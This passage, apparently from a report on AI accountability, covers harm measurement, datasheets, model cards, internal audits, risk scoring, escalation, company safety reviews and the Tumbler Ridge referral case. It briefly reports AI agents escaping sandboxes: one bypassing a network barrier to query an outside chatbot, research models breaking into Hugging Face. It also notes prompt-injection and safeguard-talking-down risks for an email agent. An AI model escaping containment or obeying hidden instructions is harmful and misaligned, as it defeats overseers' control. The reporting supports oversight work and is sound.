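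The two measures also count different things. Béjar said that at Facebook, before 2015, well over 90% of the problems users reported broke no rule. Half of the bad experiences that teenagers flagged as their most intense looked harmless to outsiders. On Instagram, 68.6% of people who had received unwanted advances said the advances came in private messages, which an estimate based on views of posts would miss.

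Detection rates can mislead too. The Senate Judiciary Committee's account of the hearing contrasts the survey with Meta's published claim that it found nearly 66% of bullying and harassment content before users reported it. That percentage can cover only content Meta knows about, so it leaves out any post that Meta's software missed and nobody reported.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the survey's figure on explicit images came from asking users about their experiences, not from reviewing posts. He is right, so the survey can't show how many posts broke Meta's rules, but that is no reason to doubt a 14-year-old who says a stranger propositioned her. Stone also said the company was proud of its progress. In late 2025 it had said it would remove nudity and explicit sexual activity for teenage users, with possible exceptions for medical and educational content.

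The survey's figures could be too high if people with a grievance were keener to take part. Its figures by age could be too low, because only 67.5% of respondents reached the age question. People who reported a problem had to answer follow-up questions first, so they had more chances to give up.

### Datasheets, impact assessments and model cards

Three kinds of document describe an AI system before it causes an incident. The earliest is the datasheet, which records what is in a dataset and how its creators made it. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its characteristics and recommended uses. Their questions cover a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and maintenance. If the data relate to people, the creators should say whether those people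 consented and whether they can withdraw that consent.

Creators should read all the questions before they collect any data and answer them as they work. At the photo app, this might help a team notice that it was about to train the portrait filter on photographs from a single country. The finished datasheet also helps other teams decide whether the data suit their own product. Gebru and colleagues didn't want software to fill in the answers, because creators benefit mainly from having to think about the questions. They also warned that a datasheet doesn't prove that its description of the data is true.

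*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) places a social impact assessment near the start of a project, when the company can still easily abandon the idea. Staff identify how the planned use of a system might change people's health, communities, rights or ways of life, then judge how severe each harm would be in that setting. The setting matters because the same image-recognition algorithm carries very different risks when used to find tumours than when used to find cats. The assessment informs an ethics review board, which should include independent experts and people from marginalised groups.

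A model card is a document of one or two pages that accompanies a finished model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format. The card names the developer and version, the intended uses, and uses for which the model is unsuitable. It describes the training and test data, explains the choice of performance measures, and ends with ethical considerations and advice. Most importantly, it gives buyers the model's results separately for each group and for combinations of groups.

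Mitchell and colleagues hoped model cards would serve developers, buyers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* repeats a concern that the cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. A rejected job applicant would first have to know a model was involved, then find its card and understand the error rates. Companies also have some choice in what they disclose, since Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a developer might not be able to describe the training data fully.

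### An audit in five stages

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed an internal audit that brings these documents together before launch. They illustrated it with two imaginary projects: a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, and a tool that screens families for possible child abuse.

The audit begins with scoping, in which auditors read the product plan, confirm which ethical principles the company has promised to follow, and look for similar products that have caused trouble. They write the social impact assessment and an ethical review, but hardly examine the system itself. The photo booth seems unlikely to cause much more than inconvenience, while a mistake by the screening tool could lead to a child's death or break up a family.

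In the mapping stage, auditors find out who built each part of the system and how the parts connect. They interview engineers, partly to uncover undocumented assumptions, and start a list of ways the product could fail. The booth now looks less trivial, because it might exclude autistic people or people from cultures that treat smiling differently. The screening tool's false alarms could overwhelm staff and separate families, and its missed cases could leave children in danger.

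In the third stage, artifact collection, auditors use a checklist to gather documents from the development process, including model cards, datasheets and design records. If a document is missing, they may require the product team to write it, or write it themselves. The booth's datasheet shows that 77.8% of the people in the training photographs were 45 or younger, so the auditors know to check how well the booth works for older customers.

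Auditors then test the system, concentrating on the failures they consider most important. They try to make the smile detector fail with difficult pictures, and run the screening tool on varied family profiles to see whether it has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. The failure rates in these tests help them estimate how likely each failure is, and they judge its severity from the earlier assessment and interviews.

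In the final stage, reflection, auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. The company might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, leave the automatic trigger off by default and ask customers' permission before using it. It might cancel the screening tool. The auditors write a summary report and keep the supporting documents in a "design history file", a practice from the medical device industry, so that others can later work out why the company made each decision.

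Internal auditors can examine training data and unfinished models that companies withhold from outsiders, and they can object before anyone is hurt. But they work for the company they audit, and Raji and colleagues warned that an audit could turn into reputation management. Their method also doesn't specify which products to audit or how large a gap between groups is acceptable. The paper explains how to conduct an audit, but because both of its projects are imaginary, it doesn't show that audits prevent harm.

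### Why a risk score can mislead

Raji and colleagues decided what to test using an engineering method called failure modes and effects analysis, in which a team lists possible failures and ranks them. Their chart combines severity and likelihood into a rating of high, mid or low. Engineers often calculate a number instead. A team typically rates severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three ratings, as Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* applies the same formula to healthcare software.

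Two failures of the photo app might score as follows:

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The editing tool makes a nude image of a real person | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 |
| The portrait filter lightens dark skin | 5 | 7 | 2 | 70 |

The nude image is hard to detect because the user may never post it on the app, whereas a routine test on different skin tones would reveal the lightening. By these scores, engineers should deal with the nude images first. But if the team left out detection, as Raji and colleagues' chart does, the scores would be 24 and 35, and the lightening would come first. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) raises the question of whether a hazard is less severe just because we can detect it. Early detection can limit how many people a failure hurts, but that doesn't justify giving a 7 exactly three and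 a half times the weight of a 2.

The underlying problem is that the ratings are only rankings. An 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. In the hospitals that Shebl and colleagues studied, a likelihood rating of 5 meant once every six months and a 9 meant once every three or four days, so the frequency rose about fiftyfold while the rating less than doubled.

Very different risks can also get the same score. A fairly minor failure that happens often (3 × 8 × 8) and a grave one that happens rarely (8 × 3 × 8) both score 192. If the team raises each severity rating by one point, the minor failure's score rises to 256 and the grave one's to 216. Scores range from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 different values are possible, and 24 combinations of ratings produce a score of 60.

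A team can avoid this arithmetic by keeping the three ratings separate and requiring action on every failure above a certain severity, however unlikely it seems. The ratings would still be guesses, and the list of failures may be incomplete. Shebl and colleagues asked two hospital teams to predict what could go wrong with two antibiotics, and compared their predictions with 22 incidents reported over three years. The teams had predicted the kind of failure involved in 13 incidents. Seven of the other nine involved missed doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed.

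The teams also expected most failures to happen at least monthly, far more often than the incident reports suggested. They may have been too pessimistic, or staff may have reported few of the failures that occurred. The study was small, but it gives safety teams a reason to compare their predictions with their incident records, since each can reveal gaps in the other.

### How record-keeping has changed

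Studies from 2018 to 2022 often found that companies kept no documentation of their responsible AI work, according to Deng and colleagues' review. When employees did document it, they usually did so on their own initiative. More recent studies describe designated staff and standard procedures. Some teams now keep internal databases of failures that users report, to see how a system behaves outside the laboratory. Customer service and trust and safety staff also pass users' reports to the people who audit AI systems, which could help a company connect a complaint about one nude image with a flaw in its model.

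Model cards and datasheets have also spread. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) notes that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has adopted model cards. Some companies now include good documentation in employees' performance targets, which gives people a reason to do laborious work that employers rarely rewarded before.

Most of this evidence comes from what employees told researchers. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only three reported observing people at work (contextual inquiry). So the studies are better evidence that companies have created new procedures than that staff follow them carefully.

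Employees also describe problems that the new procedures haven't fixed. Ownership of a document is often unclear. At the photo app, the data, model and product teams could each assume that another team was updating the model card. Teams also use different standards, so one may rate a harm "severe" when another would rate it "moderate", which makes their records hard to combine. Engineers may change a model faster than anyone can revise its documentation, leaving a card that describes an earlier version.

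Some employees fear that documentation will become an exercise in compliance. Gebru and colleagues tried to prevent this by writing questions that couldn't be answered with just "yes" or "no", and Raji and colleagues gave similar advice about checklists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that companies require a datasheet before adding any training dataset to their registries, but a team in a hurry could satisfy that rule by copying the answers from its last project.

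## Who decides what happens to a reported risk?

In the invented incident record, the photo app's lead engineer could switch off clothing edits the same day. But an engineer usually can't cancel a feature that the company has already advertised, postpone a launch, or report a user to the police. Staff who want any of these done have to escalate, meaning they pass the concern to someone with more authority or expertise.

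### From a reviewer to an executive

Suppose a man posts a picture of his former partner on the photo app, with a threat and the name of her street. A front-line reviewer, who has seconds to decide, removes the post and sends the case to a specialist investigator. The investigator can see things the reviewer can't, such as the man's other accounts and earlier complaints about him. If the threat looks real, the investigator calls a meeting with lawyers, policy staff and the people who deal with the police. They discuss what the law lets the company disclose and which police force to contact. If they can't agree, an executive decides. A product flaw takes much the same route, from the tester who finds it to an engineer, a launch meeting and an executive.

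People higher up have more authority but usually know less about the case. An executive may see only a one-page summary of a threat that the reviewer saw firsthand. Staff at every level can also close a case, and then nobody above them hears of it. If staff at each of three levels pass on 80% of the cases that deserve an executive's attention, only about half of those cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%) will reach an executive. A company can have the most serious cases skip some levels, for example by letting reviewers call a senior investigator directly about any threat to a named person.

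Escalation takes time even when detection is fast. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training at OpenAI got past a network barrier and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI now has a central control system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Staff may still take time to decide whether to give the order, so the company also has software that automatically stops a job when it detects an internet connection.

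### Advice, delay and veto

Staff who object to a launch may have the power to advise, delay or veto. Those who can advise may recommend a change, but the person in charge may ignore it. Those who can delay may hold the launch until the product team meets a condition or a more senior person overrules them. Those with a veto can stop the launch, and the executives who want it can't overrule them.

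If a responsible AI reviewer at the photo app could only advise against clothing edits, the company might record the objection in meeting minutes and still launch the feature on schedule. With the power to delay, the reviewer could insist on a working filter first, and the head of product would have to overrule the reviewer openly to launch without one. With a veto, the reviewer could keep the feature off the app permanently. Formal power isn't always a good guide to influence, because executives may nearly always follow a respected adviser, and someone with a veto may be afraid to use it.

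OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 rulebook for dangerous capabilities, gives the decision to the company's leadership. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, recommends the safeguards that a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported, so these roles may change. In November the Safety Advisory Group was still responsible for checking decisions, and the board committee still oversaw them. The group has the final say on one matter, the public disclosure of safety incidents. Any employee can propose a disclosure, and the group decides if staff disagree, 日本時事新聞 reports.

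One argument for letting executives make the final decision on launches is that they can weigh a model's benefits against its dangers. A safety group that would be blamed for any harm, but get no credit for a useful product, might block too many launches. But executives are also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors. Giving the safety group the power to delay a launch is a compromise, because an executive still makes the final decision but has to know about the risk when making it.

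### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme applies special scrutiny to any AI system whose foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives as examples a system that prioritises patients for healthcare, a safety alarm in a factory, and cameras in public places that could discourage people from assembling.

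The programme handled more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, almost a quarter of the 1,900 or so it has received since 2019. Over 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents or other systems that act with some independence, and nearly 30% involved products Microsoft was building for a particular customer. A broader review covered nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the same year. For that review, employees answer a few factual questions about their project, and software then selects the requirements the project must meet. If an employee misjudges the project, the software could select requirements that are too lenient. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to the process.

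Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars for office workers, needed a Sensitive Use review because it can act on a user's behalf. The Sensitive Uses team worked with Microsoft's red team to identify the main risks, which included users talking the agent out of its safeguards and attackers hiding instructions in material the agent reads. The product team then built tests for these risks and added protections. Cowork must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions, and it can't open files the user couldn't open. Microsoft says the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance", which doesn't tell readers how often attacks still succeeded.

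Staff can decide how to handle many reported risks without an executive. Before launching the image generator MAI-Image-1, a Microsoft team found that the model sometimes put children in pictures when the user hadn't asked for them. The team made the safety filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

These cases show that reviews can change a product, but they aren't evidence that reviewers can stop one. Microsoft describes the Sensitive Uses team's work as guidance, and *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) uses the phrase "hands-on counseling", which suggests that the team's role is to advise. In a submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the company promised to pause the development and deployment of an advanced model if it found a risk that it couldn't sufficiently reduce. Microsoft also says it has turned down specific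 AI applications, according to Biometric Update's 2023 article *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. Even if it has, an executive may have made those decisions on the reviewers' advice.

### OpenAI's reviews before each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review each time before the model moves to the next stage.

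During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated computing environment because it doesn't yet trust the model's training to prevent harm. 日本時事新聞 explains that the risk changes sharply when employees start using the model for ordinary work, since it can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before that, staff test whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily they can monitor it. Before a public release, they run more safety tests, attack the model with automated tools and publish the results. Outside testers also examine the most capable models. If the evidence doesn't meet the required standard, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the release.

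Reviewing a model before internal use is important because it can do damage before it has any customers. A review only before public release would have come too late in July 2026, when OpenAI research models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

OpenAI has stopped work several times since then. In August it disclosed that it had suspended part of the training of its newest model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. After the agent reached the outside chatbot in September, OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. These pauses are stronger evidence than a written policy, because delays give competitors a chance to get ahead. But the September halt, like the tightening of the safeguards, followed an incident, so it doesn't show that a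 scheduled review would stop a model that had not yet caused trouble.

The reviews also depend on what counts as enough evidence. In September OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing the most advanced kind of training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used by aviation and nuclear power companies, as an "aspirational north star". Until there is an agreed standard, the people who decide whether a model passes also largely set the criteria.

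The two companies' methods would catch different problems. Microsoft's criteria would flag even a fairly weak model if it decides who gets medical treatment. OpenAI's stages are better suited to a powerful model that could cause harm before anyone has chosen a use for it. A company that makes both kinds of product would need to use both methods.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

While staff disagree about whether to report a dangerous user, the police get no warning, so an executive who declines to act has something like a veto over reporting. By contrast, a company can hold back a product while staff argue about whether to launch it.

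In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violence. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter of 26 February 2026 to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. Staff reviewed the account to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police because, O'Leary wrote, they had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold.

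The Wall Street Journal reported an internal debate that O'Leary did not mention. About a dozen employees discussed the account, according to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some thought the messages might point to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it. A spokeswoman told the newspaper that the user's activity hadn't met the bar for a referral, which was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

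On 10 February 2026, eight months after the ban, the account's 18-year-old owner killed two family members at home and then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the authorities. The attacker then died by suicide. About two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, after it learned of the attack. Once the attacker's name became public, the company discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, and it gave that account to the police too. In September, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that a Mother Jones journalist was still waiting to hear whether OpenAI's systems had ever flagged the second account. If they had, staff would have had another chance to escalate.

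O'Leary wrote her letter two days after Solomon and other ministers questioned the company at a meeting. She said OpenAI had made its criteria for referrals more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent danger without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on the automated system's thresholds.

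Some of this work had begun before the attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started consulting experts on its criteria "several months ago", but she didn't give a date for the new criteria. She also didn't say whether staff had used the relaxed criteria to review accounts they had already banned.

In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for the failure to alert the police. That month the company explained its policies in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), and its public wording still referred to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The change may therefore be in how staff interpret those words and what evidence they accept.

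### Who overruled whom?

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April, and people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints in September. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. The September complaints also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under former political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman approved it.

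The plaintiffs in that complaint make the allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it but don't know it firsthand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the original decision. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, not to Lehane, and denied that politics or public relations had played any part.

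OpenAI and the plaintiffs agree that the automated system flagged the account, staff reviewed it, and the company banned the user without telling the police. The Wall Street Journal's account of a disagreement among staff fits both versions. The two sides dispute who made the decision and why. In the statements Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't say whether the investigators recommended a referral, or who turned it down.

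The answer affects what OpenAI should change. If staff correctly applied a rule that was too strict, as O'Leary's letter implies, the remedy is a better rule. If trained investigators judged the threat credible and managers overruled them, a better rule might not help, because managers could overrule them again. In that case, OpenAI could let investigators make referrals themselves, or require anyone who rejects their advice to record the reasons. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves when the people who check the safety systems also profit from them.

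It is also uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The plaintiffs point out that local police already knew the attacker. According to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026), officers had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A warning from OpenAI might have persuaded them to intervene again, but their earlier visits hadn't prevented the attack, and another intervention might not have either. In December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that US free-speech law protects ChatGPT users' right to receive information.

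### How likely does an attack have to be?

A company can never be sure that a user will attack someone, so it has to decide how much risk justifies referring the user to the police. That depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that missing a preventable attack is *H* times as bad as a wrongful referral, meaning one that prevents nothing. Let *p* be the chance that a referral would prevent an attack.

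A referral has a 1 − *p* chance of doing one unit of harm for no benefit, while staying silent has a *p* chance of allowing *H* units of harm. The company should therefore make the referral when *p* × *H* is greater than 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *H*).

| How many times worse a missed attack is (*H*) | Minimum chance that a referral prevents an attack | Referrals per attack prevented, at that minimum |
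|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 11 |
| 100 | 1% | 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,001 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 10,001 |

With *H* at 1,000, the company should make a referral once the chance of preventing an attack exceeds about 0.1%. In borderline cases, it would make roughly 1,000 referrals for each attack prevented, which is the worst ratio it should accept. The overall ratio would be better because many referrals would concern more dangerous people.

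The chance of preventing an attack is lower than the chance that the user will commit one, because the police may not respond or may fail to stop it. If the police stopped one in five of the attackers they heard about, a user would need to have a 0.5% chance of attacking to reach the 0.1% threshold.

Nobody can read a set of messages and tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.01% risk, so staff couldn't use the formula to decide individual cases. The formula is more useful for checking whether a rule makes sense. If staff referred cases only when they saw at least a 10% chance of preventing an attack, they would be acting as if a missed attack were just nine times as bad as a wrongful referral. That is hard to defend if the attack could be a school shooting and the wrongful referral would lead to a short, polite visit from a police officer.

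The formula also gives staff a reason to take disagreement seriously. When several trained people in a group of twelve think a threat is real, it is hard to be confident that the risk is below one in 200. A company that accepted *H* = 1,000 might therefore tell the police whenever a substantial minority of its investigators wanted to.

### Privacy, police visits and police time

The case for a low threshold depends on wrongful referrals doing little harm, but some would do a great deal. The person reported might be a novelist researching a plot, a teenager making a tasteless joke, or someone with unwanted violent thoughts who was asking for help. A phone call from the police might only embarrass them, but armed officers at the door of someone in a mental health crisis could kill that person. If that happened in one wrongful referral in 1,000, a company making only borderline referrals at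 *H* = 1,000 would cause about one death for each attack it prevented. The right value of *H* therefore depends partly on how the local police behave, which can vary greatly between countries and even towns.

O'Leary's letter also appeals to privacy. She wrote that OpenAI has to look for signs of serious violence while protecting the vast majority of users, who do nothing wrong. A referral reveals private conversations to people who can search a home or make an arrest. The police also learn about someone they hadn't asked about, unlike when OpenAI answers a police request. OpenAI (2026) has a separate policy for such requests, under which it discloses user data in response to a valid legal demand, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

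By the time staff debate a referral, software has scanned the conversation and employees may have read it, so the user has already lost some privacy. Not involving the police limits further loss. But referrals can also affect people whom the company never reports. If users think a chatbot might report them, some will stop discussing violent thoughts with it, including people it could have encouraged to get help. Dangerous users may also become more careful, leaving the company with fewer warnings. If these effects do as much harm, per wrongful referral, as the referral does to the person reported, the total harm of a wrongful referral doubles, so *H* falls from 1,000 to 500 and the threshold rises to about 0.2%.

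Police time is another limit. If a police unit can properly investigate 50 tips a month, but companies send it 500 and it can't tell which are the most serious, it will investigate one in ten. A referral that had a 0.1% chance of preventing an attack when the unit could investigate every tip now has a 0.01% chance, well below the threshold for *H* = 1,000. The extra referrals also take attention away from the strongest cases. A company can reduce this problem by sending fewer tips, or by ranking them and explaining the evidence for each, but it can't solve it alone because other companies may be sending tips to the same officers.

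These drawbacks are the best argument for a rule that requires "credible and imminent" danger. Such a rule keeps the number of referrals small, and staff can apply it fairly consistently by looking for a target, a weapon and a date. It also leaves less room for prejudice about who seems dangerous. A more flexible rule depends more on judgement, so it matters more who makes the final decision.

Requiring a danger to be credible screens out jokes and fiction, but adding that it must be imminent also screens out people who may attack months later. OpenAI's reviewers may have been right that no attack was imminent in June 2025, since the shooting was eight months away. Imminence is a sensible test for sending officers to a house that night, but its absence is a weaker reason for telling the police nothing, because an early warning gives them more time to talk to the person, contact the family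 or check for guns. However, more of the people they visit would have changed their minds without any help. A company could keep a strict test for emergency calls and set a lower one for non-urgent reports, if the police had someone to receive them.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). At that rate it would make about 800 a year, and if each had a 0.1% chance of preventing an attack, they would prevent slightly less than one attack a year on average. But the total doesn't show how strong the cases were, and Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison. The figure could reflect a high threshold for referral applied to thousands of worrying accounts or a low one applied to a few hundred. OpenAI has promised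 its first Community Safety Report for early 2027.

Staff also have options short of calling the police. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July 2026 the company has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. These measures do less harm than a mistaken police visit, so a smaller risk can justify them. But a ban by itself only stops the person from using that account, without alerting anyone who may be able to help. OpenAI has said that after the June 2025 ban, it didn't know the same person was using ChatGPT again until after the shooting.

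## What limits the influence of safety and ethics staff?

A reviewer without a veto has to persuade other people. Researchers studying why those people often go ahead despite objections have mostly asked the reviewers and their colleagues. Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies is the largest collection of these answers. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases for others, and followed citations until they stopped finding anything new. They kept only peer-reviewed work, published by August 2025, in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or otherwise studied people who build AI in industry. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of this kind, so they know the field well but aren't assessing it as outsiders.

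### Formal jobs, low priority

Deng and colleagues found reports in more than 120 of the 161 papers that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. The complaint appears in papers from both 2019 and 2025. Staff described teams that were too small, timetables and budgets that product teams had set, and resistance from leaders whenever a fix would cost money or delay a launch. The problem was worse at start-ups than at large companies, because firms that may soon run out of money have little to spend on bias testing.

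These figures count papers, so they don't mean that three-quarters of companies neglect the work. A paper counts if it mentions the problem at all, and different researchers may have interviewed people from the same few firms.

The review also found that the shift from individual initiative to designated staff extends well beyond documentation. Recent studies describe engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts whose job is responsible AI, along with oversight committees and compulsory checks. Vaast, whose work the review covers, interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and in the second interviews they thought their industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of change than comparing two different groups. However, a company can easily create formal jobs for this work and still give it low priority,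 for example by hiring six fairness specialists and giving them four days to test a product.

The United States is the largest source of participants in these studies. About 80% of the studies (130) included American participants, while only nine included anyone from Asia. The review also gives the American share as 38.42%, perhaps because that figure counts something other than papers. Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pace and the stakes may produce different problems.

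Interviews are the main method in the 161 studies, only two of which ran controlled experiments. An ethics specialist can reliably say whether she first heard about a product a week before its launch, but she is less able to judge whether the product manager was wrong to launch it, because she may not have seen what the manager knew about customers, competitors or the effects of a delay.

### The launch date

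In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at how good intentions fail. They spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars, contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms. Many people refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because unhappy staff have more reason to talk, but the people with the worst stories may have signed the strictest agreements.

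Few interviewees met open hostility. Product teams usually said they would like to help but ran out of time. Senior managers set launch dates, partly to impress investors, and product managers decided how to use the staff and money available before those dates. An ethics specialist who wanted a new dataset, or two weeks of an engineer's time, had to ask a product manager to give up part of the project's budget.

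Suppose the photo app's portrait filter is due out on 1 June, and an ethics reviewer first sees it on 15 May. She finds that it lightens dark skin. The team would need eight weeks to fix it: three to collect better photographs, two to label them, and three to retrain and test the model. She can only accept the flaw or ask the company to miss its launch date. If she had seen the plan in January, the team could have collected the right photographs from the start, with no delay and little extra cost.

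The interviewees described good results when teams consulted them while a product was still an idea, and last-minute scrambles when teams came to them with a finished model. Several wanted senior managers to require early reviews and to let ethics staff insist on changes.

Managers have reasons to protect a launch date. If a photo app has a new tool that describes pictures aloud to 20,000 blind users, an extra month of testing makes them all wait another month for it. The wait is worthwhile if the tool might misread the label on a medicine bottle, but probably not if it sometimes gets the colour of a sofa wrong. A reviewer whose job is to look for harms may give too little weight to the benefits when judging whether to delay.

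Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director at a large technology company, whom they call Siva, who had never consulted its fairness team. He said that a small team couldn't keep auditing every product, and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He has a point about the team's capacity. If ten reviewers each need two weeks per product, they can review about 250 products a year, so a company that makes 2,000 significant changes a year would have to launch most of them without a specialist review. Siva also said that ethical problems rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Because he never consulted the people who look for such problems, the fact that he rarely heard of any is weak evidence that they were rare.

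Specialists can also be wrong. Deng and colleagues reviewed more than 120 papers and found that even people whose job includes responsible AI often lack the necessary expertise. In one study, participants tried to make a model fair to women by deleting the column that recorded each person's sex. This often fails, because a model can infer sex from other information, such as a first name or job history, and without the column it is hard to check whether the model still discriminates. In another study, people ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant. A product manager who questions an ethics finding may therefore be right to do so. But some of these mistakes come from the shortage of time and training that the staff complain about.

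### What a company can count

Many technology companies choose a "North Star" metric, such as revenue or the number of monthly users, and give each team targets that contribute to it. Promotions can depend on meeting those targets. Ali and colleagues interviewed a trust and safety worker who had once been advised that persuading the chief executive to adopt an ethics measure as a North Star would change everything.

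Such a measure is hard to design because companies can usually see a precaution's drawbacks sooner than its benefits. Suppose the photo app tests a warning that appears before users share a picture of someone else. For a month, it shows the warning to 100,000 people and compares them with 100,000 who don't see it. Without the warning, 30,000 people share such a picture. With it, 29,400 do, a 2% drop that is unlikely to be chance in groups this large. Suppose also that one user in 100,000 shares an intimate picture of a former partner each month, and that the warning prevents half of these cases. The company would expect one case in the group without the warning and half a case in the group with it, so the experiment would almost certainly miss the prevented abuse, even though it would reliably show the drop in sharing.

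An intern whom Ali and colleagues call James faced a similar problem at a company that made money from user engagement. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by letting harmful material spread than by slowing it down. He never saw strong enough evidence of this while he worked there, so the company kept its priorities by default.

Ethics staff also struggle to give engineers a target. When one interviewee recommended a fairness toolkit, engineers would ask whether their model had to score 80% or 85%. He often had no answer, because the law didn't set a figure and different products call for different kinds of fairness. The question was reasonable, since a product team can't plan its work or know when it has finished without knowing what counts as good enough.

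Product teams also feared that fairness work would make their models less accurate. The trust and safety interviewee often heard this concern but said he hadn't seen accuracy fall. His experience doesn't rule it out, and some precautions do make a product worse in other ways. Microsoft's stricter filter on its image generator, for example, also blocked some harmless pictures.

### Reorganisations

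Without formal authority, ethics staff depend on people they know. One interviewee would find out which member of a product team had the most influence, then make sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. Learning who has influence takes months, and that knowledge loses much of its value when the company moves the team to another department.

Ali and colleagues' interviewees described frequent reorganisations. One of them, James, had three managers during a three-month internship and couldn't find out what earlier staff had tried. He compared reorganising to the experiments companies run on their websites, where they keep whatever change seems to improve the figures.

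When a reorganisation changes who manages whom, an ethics adviser loses more influence than a product engineer loses authority over her own code, because the adviser's influence consists largely of relationships. Companies usually reorganise to move people quickly to whatever customers now need. They don't do it to weaken ethics staff, and product teams find it stressful too.

### Decoupling

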